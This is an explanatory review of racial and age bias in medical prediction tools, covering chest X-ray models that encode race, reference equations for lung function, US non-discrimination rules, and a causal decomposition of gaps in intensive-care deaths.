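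Balancing the groups by age does not help young patients. If a model misses 40% of ill people under 40 and 15% of older ones, whatever their race, balancing closes the race gap, but the model still misses 40% of ill people under 40. This may be a reasonable result of low disease rates, but a hospital that uses the model to choose who sees a doctor first has to decide whether it can accept so many missed cases.

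Lower thresholds would find more of the missed cases but also cause more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn against separate thresholds for each group, because small combined groups give unreliable estimates and people don't always fit one racial category or choose the same one each time. One alternative, which doesn't require the patient's race, is to set separate thresholds for different X-ray views. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis this way.

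Thresholds can also depend on the disease. Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, gave rare findings more weight in training and then chose thresholds to suit them. On a Vietnamese dataset, the share of rare findings missed in the worst-off age group fell from 82% to 13%. On data from Boston, the model still missed 74% of rare findings across all patients after a similar change of thresholds.

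## Race in X-rays and vital signs: is a hidden surrogate used?

The dispute over missed disease on chest X-rays left open whether the models detect a patient's race and use it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can identify race from X-rays, which radiologists had commonly assumed was impossible. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays from three American hospitals, CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck, and the networks succeeded on every type of image.

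The researchers measured success with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the ranking measure from the earlier cases. Here it is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random member of a racial group than to a random patient outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUC of 0.74 can label about two patients in three correctly, and one with an AUC of 0.97 about nine in ten.

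The models predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers looked for a known surrogate for race that could explain these results. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65.

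The researchers also tested the networks on degraded images. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough for nearly the same result. When a filter left only fine texture, radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but the networks still recognised race. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Race information seems to be spread through the whole image, which makes it hard to remove.

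Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race, and acknowledge that their study found no new differences in how well models diagnose disease. Their experiments therefore don't establish their conclusion that medical models appear to use this ability in ways that produce different outcomes for different racial groups.

### Vital signs

Vital signs also carry information about race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, matched 844 Black with 844 White intensive-care patients by age, sex, admission diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation with an AUC of 0.74. Logistic regression reached only 0.61, so a large part of the signal lies in combinations of variables and nonlinear relationships, which a developer would miss by checking one variable at a time.

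Part of the signal for race comes from the pulse oximeter, which reads too high in people with dark skin. Models given heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings predicted race with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 when oxygen measurements from an artery replaced the oximeter readings. Using both gave 0.72. Blood pressure predicted race about equally well whether measured by arm cuff (0.64) or arterial line (0.63). The researchers did not match patients by hospital, so the models may partly have been identifying hospitals that serve different populations or use different equipment.

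Deleting the race column from an intensive-care model's data leaves much of the information about race in place. Some of it is in the oximeter readings, which doctors need.

### Predictable, encoded and used

Race may be predictable from the data without being present in a model's internal features, and it may be present in those features without affecting the diagnosis. A diagnostic network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer computes a score as a weighted sum of them.

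Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two features, the contrast of the image and the amount of fluid around the lungs, and that contrast differs by race. If the last layer calculates its score for pleural effusion as 0 × contrast + 1 × fluid, the features encode race but the score doesn't use that information. If the last layer uses 0.2 × contrast + 1 × fluid, two patients with the same amount of fluid can get different scores, and on average these scores differ by race. Race can be predicted equally well from the features of both networks, so being able to predict it doesn't show whether it affects the score.

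### The frozen-model test

*Reading Race* (2021), an early version of Gichoya and colleagues' study, tried to find out whether disease models use race. The researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze its weights, and replaced the last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and they concluded that disease models are likely to pick up racial cues and use them in their decisions. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied the same test to models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images and found that all of them encode demographic information.

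Glocker and colleagues ran the test on networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. The table gives the AUC for predicting each group in the Stanford data.

| How the frozen weights were set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
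| Random | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs predicted race as accurately as the disease model's features. Even random weights gave results well above chance. Random features mix pixels arbitrarily but keep some of the image's information, and the new layer learns to predict race from it. The test therefore mostly measures how much race information the image contains.

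Finding no race information in the features would have been informative, because a last layer can't use information that the features lack. But if random weights score 0.67, almost no network will produce that result. The comparison with the photograph network is more useful, and it showed that training on disease added no measurable race information.

Yang and colleagues used a similar test on CheXzero. On 480 Boston X-rays, a new layer trained on its features predicted patients' demographic characteristics better than three radiologists did. The radiologists had no training for this task, and the comparison does not show whether CheXzero uses these characteristics to diagnose disease.

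### Training on disease and race together

Glocker and colleagues then trained one network to predict disease, race and sex, with shared features and a separate last layer for each task. Learning about race did not improve the diagnoses, as it should have if race helped to detect disease. The AUC for "no finding" was 0.86 at Stanford, compared with 0.87 for the network trained only on disease, and both networks scored 0.85 in Boston.

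One objection to this result is that the disease network might already infer race so well that the labels add nothing, the separability problem that Pfohl and colleagues' simulations exposed. But the jointly trained network predicted race with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the frozen-model test did on the disease network. If the disease network uses race, it has much weaker information about it than the jointly trained network does.

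The researchers also directly inspected the 1,024 features their network produced for each X-ray. They used principal component analysis on the resampled test set to find the few directions along which these features vary most. In the disease network, the main direction separated ill from healthy patients, and neither race nor sex showed a visible pattern along it. In the joint network, the main direction mostly reflected sex, while disease and race lay along different ones.

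This is moderately reassuring, but principal component analysis always produces perpendicular directions, so their separation isn't evidence on its own. The last layer may also use weaker directions that the plots don't show. Scores for pleural effusion, the condition where a gap remained after resampling, still differed for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models used race, but warned that visual inspection can miss weak links.

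The answer may also depend on the model. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, found more pronounced differences between groups in the features of a foundation model, a large network that developers train once and reuse for many tasks.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed how strongly a network encodes a sensitive characteristic and tested whether its errors changed too. They defined a shortcut as an effect of the characteristic that makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

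Their method adds a second output layer that predicts the characteristic during training. A positive setting pushes the shared features to carry more information about the characteristic, or less if the setting is negative. The researchers trained 125 networks per task, using 25 settings with five random starts each. They then measured how well each network's frozen features predicted the characteristic and how much its error rates varied with it. If stronger encoding goes with more unequal errors, the model is taking a shortcut.

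One study examined race encoding in networks using Stanford X-rays labelled for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The rank correlation between race encoding and the gap in error rates between Black and White patients was 0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some networks were as accurate as the ordinary one and had more equal error rates, so the ordinary network's race information was not needed for overall accuracy.

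For pleural effusion, the study tested age and altered the training data to see whether the method would detect the change. The table also includes a model that recognises acne in skin images. A positive correlation means that networks that encoded age more strongly had more unequal errors.

| Condition and training data | Average age difference between patients with and without it | Correlation |
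|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, age difference exaggerated | 11 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | close to 0 | −0.12, not significant |
| Acne, original data | 19 years | 0.18, not significant |

The method found the shortcut that the researchers had planted and found none when they balanced the ages. How well the networks encoded age would not have shown whether they used the shortcut. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and by about 47% after training on exaggerated data.

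For acne, by contrast, the model encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients, but changing the encoding made no consistent difference. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as too few older patients in the data or acne that looks different in older people.

Shortcut testing detects an effect but doesn't measure its size. It also relies on error rates, which can differ between groups without bias when a disease is more common in one of them. If enlarged hearts are more common in Black patients, weakening the race encoding could bring even an accurate network's error rates closer together, and the test could falsely detect a shortcut. Some networks are equally accurate and have more equal error rates, which is evidence against that explanation, but an average AUC can hide worse predictions for a small group.

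### Changing how the images are made

The way a hospital takes an X-ray can also carry information about race. Staff usually X-ray standing patients from behind and bedridden patients from the front, using a portable machine. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays, the view becomes a surrogate for race. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that such settings affect how well AI recognises race, and that addressing them, partly with the per-view thresholds mentioned earlier, reduces the racial gap in missed disease.

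In an invented example, a model with one threshold for all images misses 10% of ill patients of either race on bedside images and 30% on standing images. If 60% of ill White patients and 40% of ill Black patients have bedside images, the model misses 18% of the White patients and 22% of the Black patients. If the hospital instead sets a threshold for each view so that the model misses 20% on both, it also misses 20% in both groups. The hospital doesn't need to record patients' race or remove information about race from the model's features, but the model will raise more false alarms on standing images than it did with the shared threshold.

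Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks recognised race about as well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. Both results can be right if the view is one of several sources of race information. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) describe the view as a major contributor. They tested whether simple changes to the image could remove some of the race information that comes from other sources. They trained disease networks on Boston X-rays, then tested them on other Boston patients and on patients at Stanford. They cropped each image to a box around the lungs, blacked out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, or adjusted the local contrast. They measured race encoding with the frozen-model test.

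| Change to the image | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Disease AUC, Boston | Disease AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

At Stanford, cropping reduced the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and left diagnostic performance nearly unchanged. In Boston, it had no effect on race encoding. Sutariya and Petersen present cropping as a way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but they measured whether the model encodes race, not whether it uses race to make a diagnosis. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups is closer to what matters for patients. With cropping, it fell slightly at Stanford, from 0.078 to 0.068, and rose slightly in Boston, from 0.033 to 0.035.

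Masking removed the most race information and did the most damage to diagnosis at Stanford. The researchers suggest that masking discards useful parts of the image and creates artificial edges. Race information is present almost everywhere in the image, so any method that removes a lot of it is likely to remove signs of disease too.

### Removing race from the features

Developers can also remove race from the features instead of changing the image. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied this method to 24 patient characteristics in six foundation models, using 230,697 Boston X-rays. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear regression could predict from it, retrained the disease classifier and recorded how much its AUC fell.

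| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the features | Fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict from the features than race was, but removing information about it reduced accuracy by twelve times as much. The loss depended mainly on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the X-ray findings. These classifiers therefore made little use of race, at least in the linear form that the method removes. A more flexible network could still predict race from the features after this removal, with an AUC of 0.91, so a similarly flexible classifier might still use it.

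Removing race also did not close the gap between racial groups. The difference in AUC between the best and worst of four groups averaged 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Some of that gap is probably noise. The groups' average AUCs across all findings were between 0.752 and 0.767, and Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the best and worst of several groups will differ by chance even if the model performs equally well for all of them.

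Lotfinia and colleagues found more consistent racial differences in false alarms at a shared threshold, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding at one hospital and 6 at the other. They then trained 22 more networks, in some cases adding each patient's race to the training reports or deleting demographic terms from them, and included one network with random weights. The pattern was the same. The network with random weights had learned nothing about race, so these gaps can arise without a network that has learned to recognise it, though the classifier trained on its features could still use any race information they retain.

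### What removal can discard

Some patient characteristics are medically informative. Brown and colleagues note that melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin and keloid scarring in people with darker skin, so a skin model that ignores these differences may perform worse.

Removal can also damage a feature that is related to race only because the disease is more common in one group. Suppose a feature measures heart size, with a value of 70 for patients with an enlarged heart and 50 for everyone else. If 20% of White patients and 30% of Black patients have an enlarged heart, the averages are 54 and 56. Kim and colleagues used a method that subtracts each group's average, so a White patient with an enlarged heart gets 16 and a Black patient with the same heart gets 14. The groups now have the same average, but equally ill patients have different values. In the real data, removing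 heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, widened the average racial gap in AUC from 0.071 to 0.079.

Age is a harder case because models do use it. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed age, sex and race together from the features of foundation models and retrained classifiers on Stanford X-rays. Before the removal, classifiers using one model's features missed illness in patients under 40 more often than in those aged 60 to 80, by 16.7 percentage points. Afterward, the gap was 5.4 points. The classifiers had missed illness slightly less often in patients aged 80 and over than in the 60 to 80 group, but now missed it 3.5 points more often. Overall AUC fell by about 0.02.

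Because fewer young people are ill, some of the information the classifiers lost was correct information about risk. Removing it still helped the young patients who were ill. The gap between Black and White patients shrank from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. With a second model, the gap shrank only from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

A fall in accuracy after age and sex are removed from the features can therefore mean that the model relied on age as a risk factor, or that ageing and the disease change the image in similar ways. *Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, retraining the classifier on the pairs, and removing age and sex again. Age no longer predicts who is ill in the matched data, so any remaining fall in accuracy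 must come from signs of disease that look like signs of age. Because any removal does some damage, Sharma subtracts the fall caused by removing ages and sexes shuffled at random between patients.

Sharma tested six foundation models on eye images and chest X-rays. On one glaucoma dataset, removing age and sex lowered the AUC by up to 0.09, but this drop disappeared after matching on age. For enlarged hearts, a small drop remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex as well. No remaining drop was larger than 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect.

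Sharma classifies all of these effects as shortcuts. That fits the glaucoma dataset, where the healthy participants were younger than the patients because of how the data were assembled. It fits other data less well, because older people do get many diseases more often, and matching on age removes that real difference in risk along with any artificial one. Sharma did not test race. Doing so would require enough matched patients in each racial group, and the glaucoma dataset's 79 pairs were already too few to match on sex as well as age.

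## Race in lung function equations: finding what a group label stands for

A model with no race field can still infer a patient's race from an X-ray. Lung function testing, by contrast, included race explicitly for years as a proxy for patient characteristics that nobody had measured.

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. The forced vital capacity (FVC) is all the air from one full breath, and the FEV1 is the part that comes out in the first second. Doctors compare these volumes with expected values, because a tall young man has larger lungs than a short old woman and both may be healthy. The expected values come from reference equations, which researchers fit to data from healthy people who have never smoked. The inputs are age, sex, height and, until recently, race. Doctors express the result as a percentage of the expected value, or as a Z-score, the number of standard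 deviations above or below it. By convention, a result is abnormal if it is lower than those of 95% of the healthy reference population.

Unlike the models in the earlier cases, a reference equation predicts the volume a patient would have if healthy. Lowering the expected value for a group therefore makes its members look healthier. Suppose a man blows out 3.0 litres and the expected value is 4.0. He reaches 75% of it, and a doctor who treats anything below 80% as abnormal will investigate. If the equation lowers the expected value to 3.5 litres because he is Black, he reaches 86% and the doctor will not investigate.

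### How race entered the expected value

In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) trace race adjustment of lung function to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who defended slavery and claimed that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. In 1974, a study of asbestos workers proposed a fixed correction factor of 1.132 between White and Black standards and attributed the difference to body build. In 1978, an American workplace rule on cotton dust required a race adjustment to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants over their test results. In 2005, professional societies began recommending race-specific equations for patients.

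The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published the best-known set of reference equations in 2012. According to *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, it used measurements from 74,187 people in 33 countries. The equations gave different expected values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average for everyone else. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports that Black people's lung function is 12% to 15% lower than that of White people of the same age, sex and height. A lower expected value is correct if the cause is body shape, but if the cause is polluted air or a deprived childhood, the equations class damage as normal.

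In 2022 the GLI refitted its equation to the same data without race, weighting people so that each of the four groups counted equally. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the new equation, GLI-Global, moves the expected FEV1 for Black adults 62% of the way from the old Black value to the old White value. If those were 3.5 and 4.0 litres, the new value would be 3.81. Doctors who use the equation are in effect treating 62% of the gap as the result of harmful conditions and 38% as harmless, but the 62% comes from the weighting, not from evidence about causes. For Asian adults the figure is 39%. An earlier study by the same research group attributed only 26% of the Black–White gap and 7% of the Asian–White gap to social conditions, though it could count only the conditions that a survey had recorded.

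### The five steps of ARC

In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the factors that race had been standing in for, so that doctors could measure those instead. Their method, ARC, has five steps.

1. Assemble reference cohorts. The researchers selected adults aged 40 to 80 who had never smoked and had no lung disease or symptoms. UK Biobank, a British volunteer study, supplied 156,526 people and NHANES, the American national health survey, 3,367. Of these, 2,029 and 739 were Black.

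2. Choose variables with a plausible effect on lung function and check that they correlate with it. The candidates were body measurements, social circumstances such as income and immigration, and exposures such as household smoke and fine particles in the air. All 15 variables tested in the British data and 21 of 23 in the American data correlated with FVC or FEV1.

3. Measure how much of the group difference each variable explains. The researchers fitted a regression of FVC on race, age and sex, then added variables one at a time and recorded how far the race coefficient shrank.

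4. Build prediction equations that leave out race and use the explanatory variables.

5. Compare these with versions that include race, both on new people from the same cohort and on a different cohort.

The race coefficient is the average difference from White participants of the same age and sex. The table shows what happened to it in the third step.

| | Black, UK | Black, US | Asian, UK | Asian, US | Hispanic, US |
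|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in FVC | −871 mL | −687 mL | −1,014 mL | −867 mL | −417 mL |
| Share explained by standing height | 17% | 5% | 39% | 60% | 126% |
| Further share explained by sitting height | 8% | 26% | 3–4% | 9% | 12% |

The 126% means that the coefficient changed sign. Hispanic Americans had smaller lungs than White Americans because they were shorter, but at the same height their lungs were slightly larger. Black and White Americans in the cohort were almost equally tall, so height explained little of the gap between them. But Black participants' sitting height was 2.3 cm lower on average, which matters because sitting height is mostly the length of the trunk, where the lungs are. After both adjustments, a gap of roughly 480 mL remained in the American data and 660 mL in the British data.

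Exposures explained almost none of the racial differences, even when the researchers left out body measurements, although people exposed to smoke or fine particles did have lower FVC. Social factors added very little after height and sitting height, but without body measurements they explained 6% to 8% of the differences in the British data and 10% to 38% in the American data.

### What a shrinking coefficient can mean

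The dependence on order matters because a variable that shrinks the race coefficient may be a consequence of deprivation rather than a harmless cause of the gap. Suppose that childhood deprivation reduces adult lung capacity by 400 mL and sitting height by 3 cm, and that it affected 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Group B's average capacity is then 200 mL lower. Adjusting for sitting height removes the whole gap, and adding childhood deprivation afterwards explains nothing more. A developer could therefore replace race with sitting height in the reference equation, but the equation would still class the 400 mL loss as normal for anyone deprived as a child. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that body measurements may already reflect some effects of exposure during growth.

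Sitting height may also be a surrogate for race. The American survey did not record it in 2007–08, so the researchers estimated it for those participants with a model that was trained on British data and used race as an input. Because these estimates depend on race, including them in a later regression can reduce the race coefficient regardless of people's actual trunk length. This makes the American 26% less reliable than the British 8%.

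Other estimates of sitting height's effect vary widely. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, which introduced GLI-Global, analysed an earlier round of the American survey and found that sitting height made predictions slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between racial and ethnic groups. Shah and colleagues attribute their larger effect to more data and more flexible models. A research summary in MDedge reports that these differences shrink by up to 50% with sitting height and up to 90% with detailed chest measurements.

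The unexplained 480 mL is just as hard to interpret. It may not be biological, because the surveys covered mainly people's current circumstances, while lungs grow in childhood and adolescence. If childhood air pollution caused the entire remainder, adjusting for smoke at home today would barely change the coefficient. Excluding everyone with lung disease or symptoms also removed the people whom bad air had harmed most. The remainder does not prove bias either, since the researchers did not test for genetic differences.

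### Prediction with and without race

In the last two steps, Shah and colleagues trained equations on British participants and measured the average absolute error in predicted FVC. In the table, "change" is how much that error changed when they added race to the same equation.

| Inputs besides age and sex | Black, UK: error | Change | Black, US: error | Change | Hispanic, US: error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
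| Height | 0.75 L | −47% | 0.62 L | −30% | 0.38 L | +22% |
| and sitting height | 0.68 L | −43% | 0.55 L | −21% | about the same | +24% |
| and waist | 0.65 L | −40% | 0.47 L | −1% | about the same | +36% |
| and immigration status | 0.51 L | −25% | 0.48 L | −11% | 0.55 L | +4% |

Compared with an equation built like GLI-Global, adding sitting height and waist cut the error for Black participants by 13% in the British data and 24% in the American data. Adding race after that still reduced the British error by 40%, so race provided a lot of information that the body measurements did not. In the American data, race added almost nothing for Black participants once the body measurements were included, although the use of estimated sitting heights may have contributed to that.

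For Hispanic Americans, adding race made the predictions worse. The British data used to fit the equation had no Hispanic category, so the researchers had to code these participants as "Other", which covered a different mixture of people in Britain.

Immigration status failed in a similar way. In the British cohort, about half of the immigrants were Black, Asian or of another minority background, compared with under 2% of everyone else, so the variable largely stood in for race. It improved predictions for Black participants in Britain but not in the United States, where only 15% of them were immigrants. For Hispanic Americans, 62% of whom were immigrants, it raised the error from 0.38 to 0.55 litres.

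A lower error also doesn't make an equation a better medical standard. These equations predict the lung function people have, but doctors want to know what it would have been in good conditions. For example, if an equation includes waist circumference and lowers the expected volume when a patient gains weight, it hides any breathing capacity lost to the extra weight.

Researchers have therefore also judged equations by patient outcomes. Several studies found that the same lung volume carries a similar risk of death in Black and White people, which suggests that the lower average volumes in Black people are not harmless. Diao, He and colleagues found in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* that race-based and race-neutral equations predict respiratory outcomes about equally well.

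Adibi and Sadatsafavi exposed a flaw in this test by adding an absurd equation that gives everyone the same expected FEV1. Among people who had smoked or had respiratory problems, its scores predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for the race-specific equations. The absurd equation probably does well because it doesn't adjust for age, so old people, who die sooner, get low scores.

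### Does leaving out race harm patients?

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), the economist Charles Manski makes the general case for keeping race. He assumes that a clinician knows the true risk for each combination of covariates and chooses the best treatment for each. Adding a covariate then can't make care worse, because the clinician can ignore it, and it improves care whenever it changes the best choice for somebody.

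Suppose a treatment does more good than harm when a patient's risk is above 10%, and two equally large groups with the same covariates have risks of 8% and 14%. A clinician who knows each patient's group treats only the second group. Without that information, the clinician estimates an 11% risk for everyone and also treats the first group, which harms that group on balance. If the risks are 6% and 12%, the estimate is 9% for everyone, and the second group misses a treatment that would benefit it. Manski concludes that race-free assessment harms patients of all races. But for any one set of covariates it harms only one of the two groups, and which one depends on whether their average risk is above the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on combining results across patients with many different covariates.

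Manski also answers the usual objections that race is a social category and that a race term needs a causal explanation. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of its effect comes from genes and how much from shared surroundings, and Manski sees no reason to treat race differently. Patients may dislike the practice, but in 2022 he knew of no research on how many do. A later survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi and colleagues found that 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input to clinical calculators and 47% with postal code. Between 22% and 43%, depending on the calculator, did not see themselves in the racial categories offered.

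The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, and the strongest objection is that they often don't. The estimated risks may differ from the true ones, as the worse predictions for Hispanic Americans show. The model may predict the wrong outcome, in which case adding race can do harm, as it did in the model that predicted health costs. Manski accepts that this is a serious problem but thinks the remedy is to change the outcome being predicted. The argument also assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's, which is false for donor organs. Even when its assumptions hold, the argument fits lung function equations poorly, because they use race to set the standard for judging a patient, not to predict illness.

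Kidney function is a closer comparison. It can be measured directly, though laboriously, so researchers can check whether the old race term, which raised the estimate for Black patients, made the estimate more accurate. If it did, an equation without the term will on average underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others. In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology nevertheless recommended that all American laboratories use a refitted equation without race. It judged the accuracy acceptable and found that the consequences would not fall disproportionately on any one group.

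Underestimating a patient's kidney function leads to earlier referral to a specialist and an earlier place on the transplant list, both of which the old race term delayed. The task force weighed these consequences as well as accuracy. Measuring cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, reduces the conflict between the two because it replaces part of what the race term approximated.

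### What societies and regulators now require

The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society recommend GLI-Global for all patients. Compared with race-specific equations, it classes more Black patients' results as abnormal and fewer White patients', according to *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*. An abnormal result can lead to treatment or disability pay, but it can also disqualify someone from working as a firefighter or having lung cancer surgery. Diao, He and colleagues estimate that the choice of equation changes disease classification, job eligibility or disability compensation for millions of people.

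Specialists and the public seem to disagree about the change. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey answered by 66 American lung specialists, of whom 64% preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. The response rate was 29%, and nearly all respondents worked in academic hospitals. In the 43-country survey, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% preferred GLI-Global.

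By May 2026, medical societies had also removed race from equations for kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept it in their calculators for thoracic surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because removing it would have reduced accuracy disproportionately for underserved groups.

American law does not ban race as an input to clinical tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health care, and a 2024 rule applies it to tools that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals, doctors and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter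 from the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services, uses the old kidney equation as an example. A hospital can switch to the race-free version, or keep the old one and make sure that Black patients don't lose referrals or transplant places because of it.

The duty to identify tools covers only those that use direct measures of race. In the rule's preamble (Federal Register, 2024), the department explains that there are too many indirect measures for hospitals to find them all, although discriminating through them remains illegal. A hospital must therefore look for a race field in a lung equation, but it has no general duty to check whether an X-ray model infers race from the image.

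In June 2026, HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the rule's provisions on race after a court struck down those on gender identity. In July, HHS stopped treating unintended racial disparities as violations of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear whether HHS would still act against a hospital whose equation unintentionally disadvantaged Black patients.

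## Deaths in intensive care: splitting a gap into causal paths

In the lung function study, the share of the racial gap that a variable explained depended on when the researchers added it to the regression. A causal diagram fixes the order by showing which variables can influence which. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) uses such a diagram to split the gap in intensive care deaths between majority and minority patients into parts with different causes.

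The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous (Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander). The American data covered 38,844 patients, 4,640 of them Black, at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. In Australia, 7.9% of Indigenous patients and 7.5% of other patients died in hospital. In Boston, 6.9% of Black patients and 7.7% of White patients died. From these rates alone, minority patients seem to have fared slightly worse in Australia and slightly better in Boston.

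### Three paths from group to death

The diagram sorts the variables into four sets:

- X is the sensitive characteristic, here Indigenous status or race.
- Z holds the confounders, which differ between the groups but which the researchers don't treat as effects of X. These are age, sex and, in Australia only, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode.
- W holds the mediators, which X may influence and which in turn affect the risk of death. These are chronic illness, the diagnosis on admission, how ill the patient was, and whether the admission was planned.
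- Y is death in hospital.

This graph has arrows from X to both W and Y, whereas Pfohl and colleagues' graphs have no arrows out of race. It links the group to death in three ways. The spurious path runs through Z, for example when one group is younger. The indirect path runs through W, for example when one group has more chronic illness. The direct path accounts for any difference that remains between patients with the same Z and W.

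One formula gives the size of all three effects:

R(a, b, c) = Σ P(death | group a, z, w) × P(w | group b, z) × P(z | group c)

The sum runs over every combination of confounders z and mediators w. The letter c sets whose ages the imagined population has, b sets whose illnesses people of each age have, and a sets whose death rates apply to people with a given record. With 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, the effects are

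direct = R(1, 0, 0) − R(0, 0, 0)

indirect = R(1, 1, 0) − R(1, 0, 0)

spurious = R(1, 1, 1) − R(1, 1, 0)

R(0, 0, 0) is the minority's actual death rate and R(1, 1, 1) is the majority's, so the three effects add up to the gap.

In the invented hospital, the condition is a mediator and there are no confounders. Suppose again that the risk of death with the condition is 40% for women and 30% for men. The average risk is then 12% for women and 15% for men. If women had men's risks but kept their own rate of the condition, their average would be 10%, so the direct effect is −2 points. If they also had the condition as often as men, their average would be 15%, so the indirect effect is +5 points. The total gap is only 3 points because the condition is more common among men but more dangerous for women, and the two effects partly cancel.

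These differences are causal effects only under strong assumptions. Apart from whatever links X with Z, no unrecorded factor may influence more than one of the group, the mediators and death. Both groups must also contain comparable patients. Plečko and colleagues checked this second assumption by removing up to 5% of patients, choosing those whose group was easiest to predict from their records, and the results hardly changed. Filling in missing Indigenous status for 58,788 Australian patients also had little effect, but neither check can detect an unrecorded common cause.

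### Opposite gaps with the same components

The table starts with the minority's death rate and changes one part of the formula at a time until it reaches the majority's. A positive change means the majority's death rate is higher along that path, so the path favours minority patients.

| | Australia: death rate | Change (points) | Boston: death rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority patients as they are | 7.9% | | 6.9% | |
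| With the majority's death rates for the same records (direct) | 8.4% | +0.5 | 7.9% | +1.0 |
| And the majority's illnesses at the same age (indirect) | 5.7% | −2.7 | 6.6% | −1.3 |
| And the majority's ages, which gives the majority as it is (spurious) | 7.5% | +1.8 | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Total gap | | −0.4 | | +0.8 |
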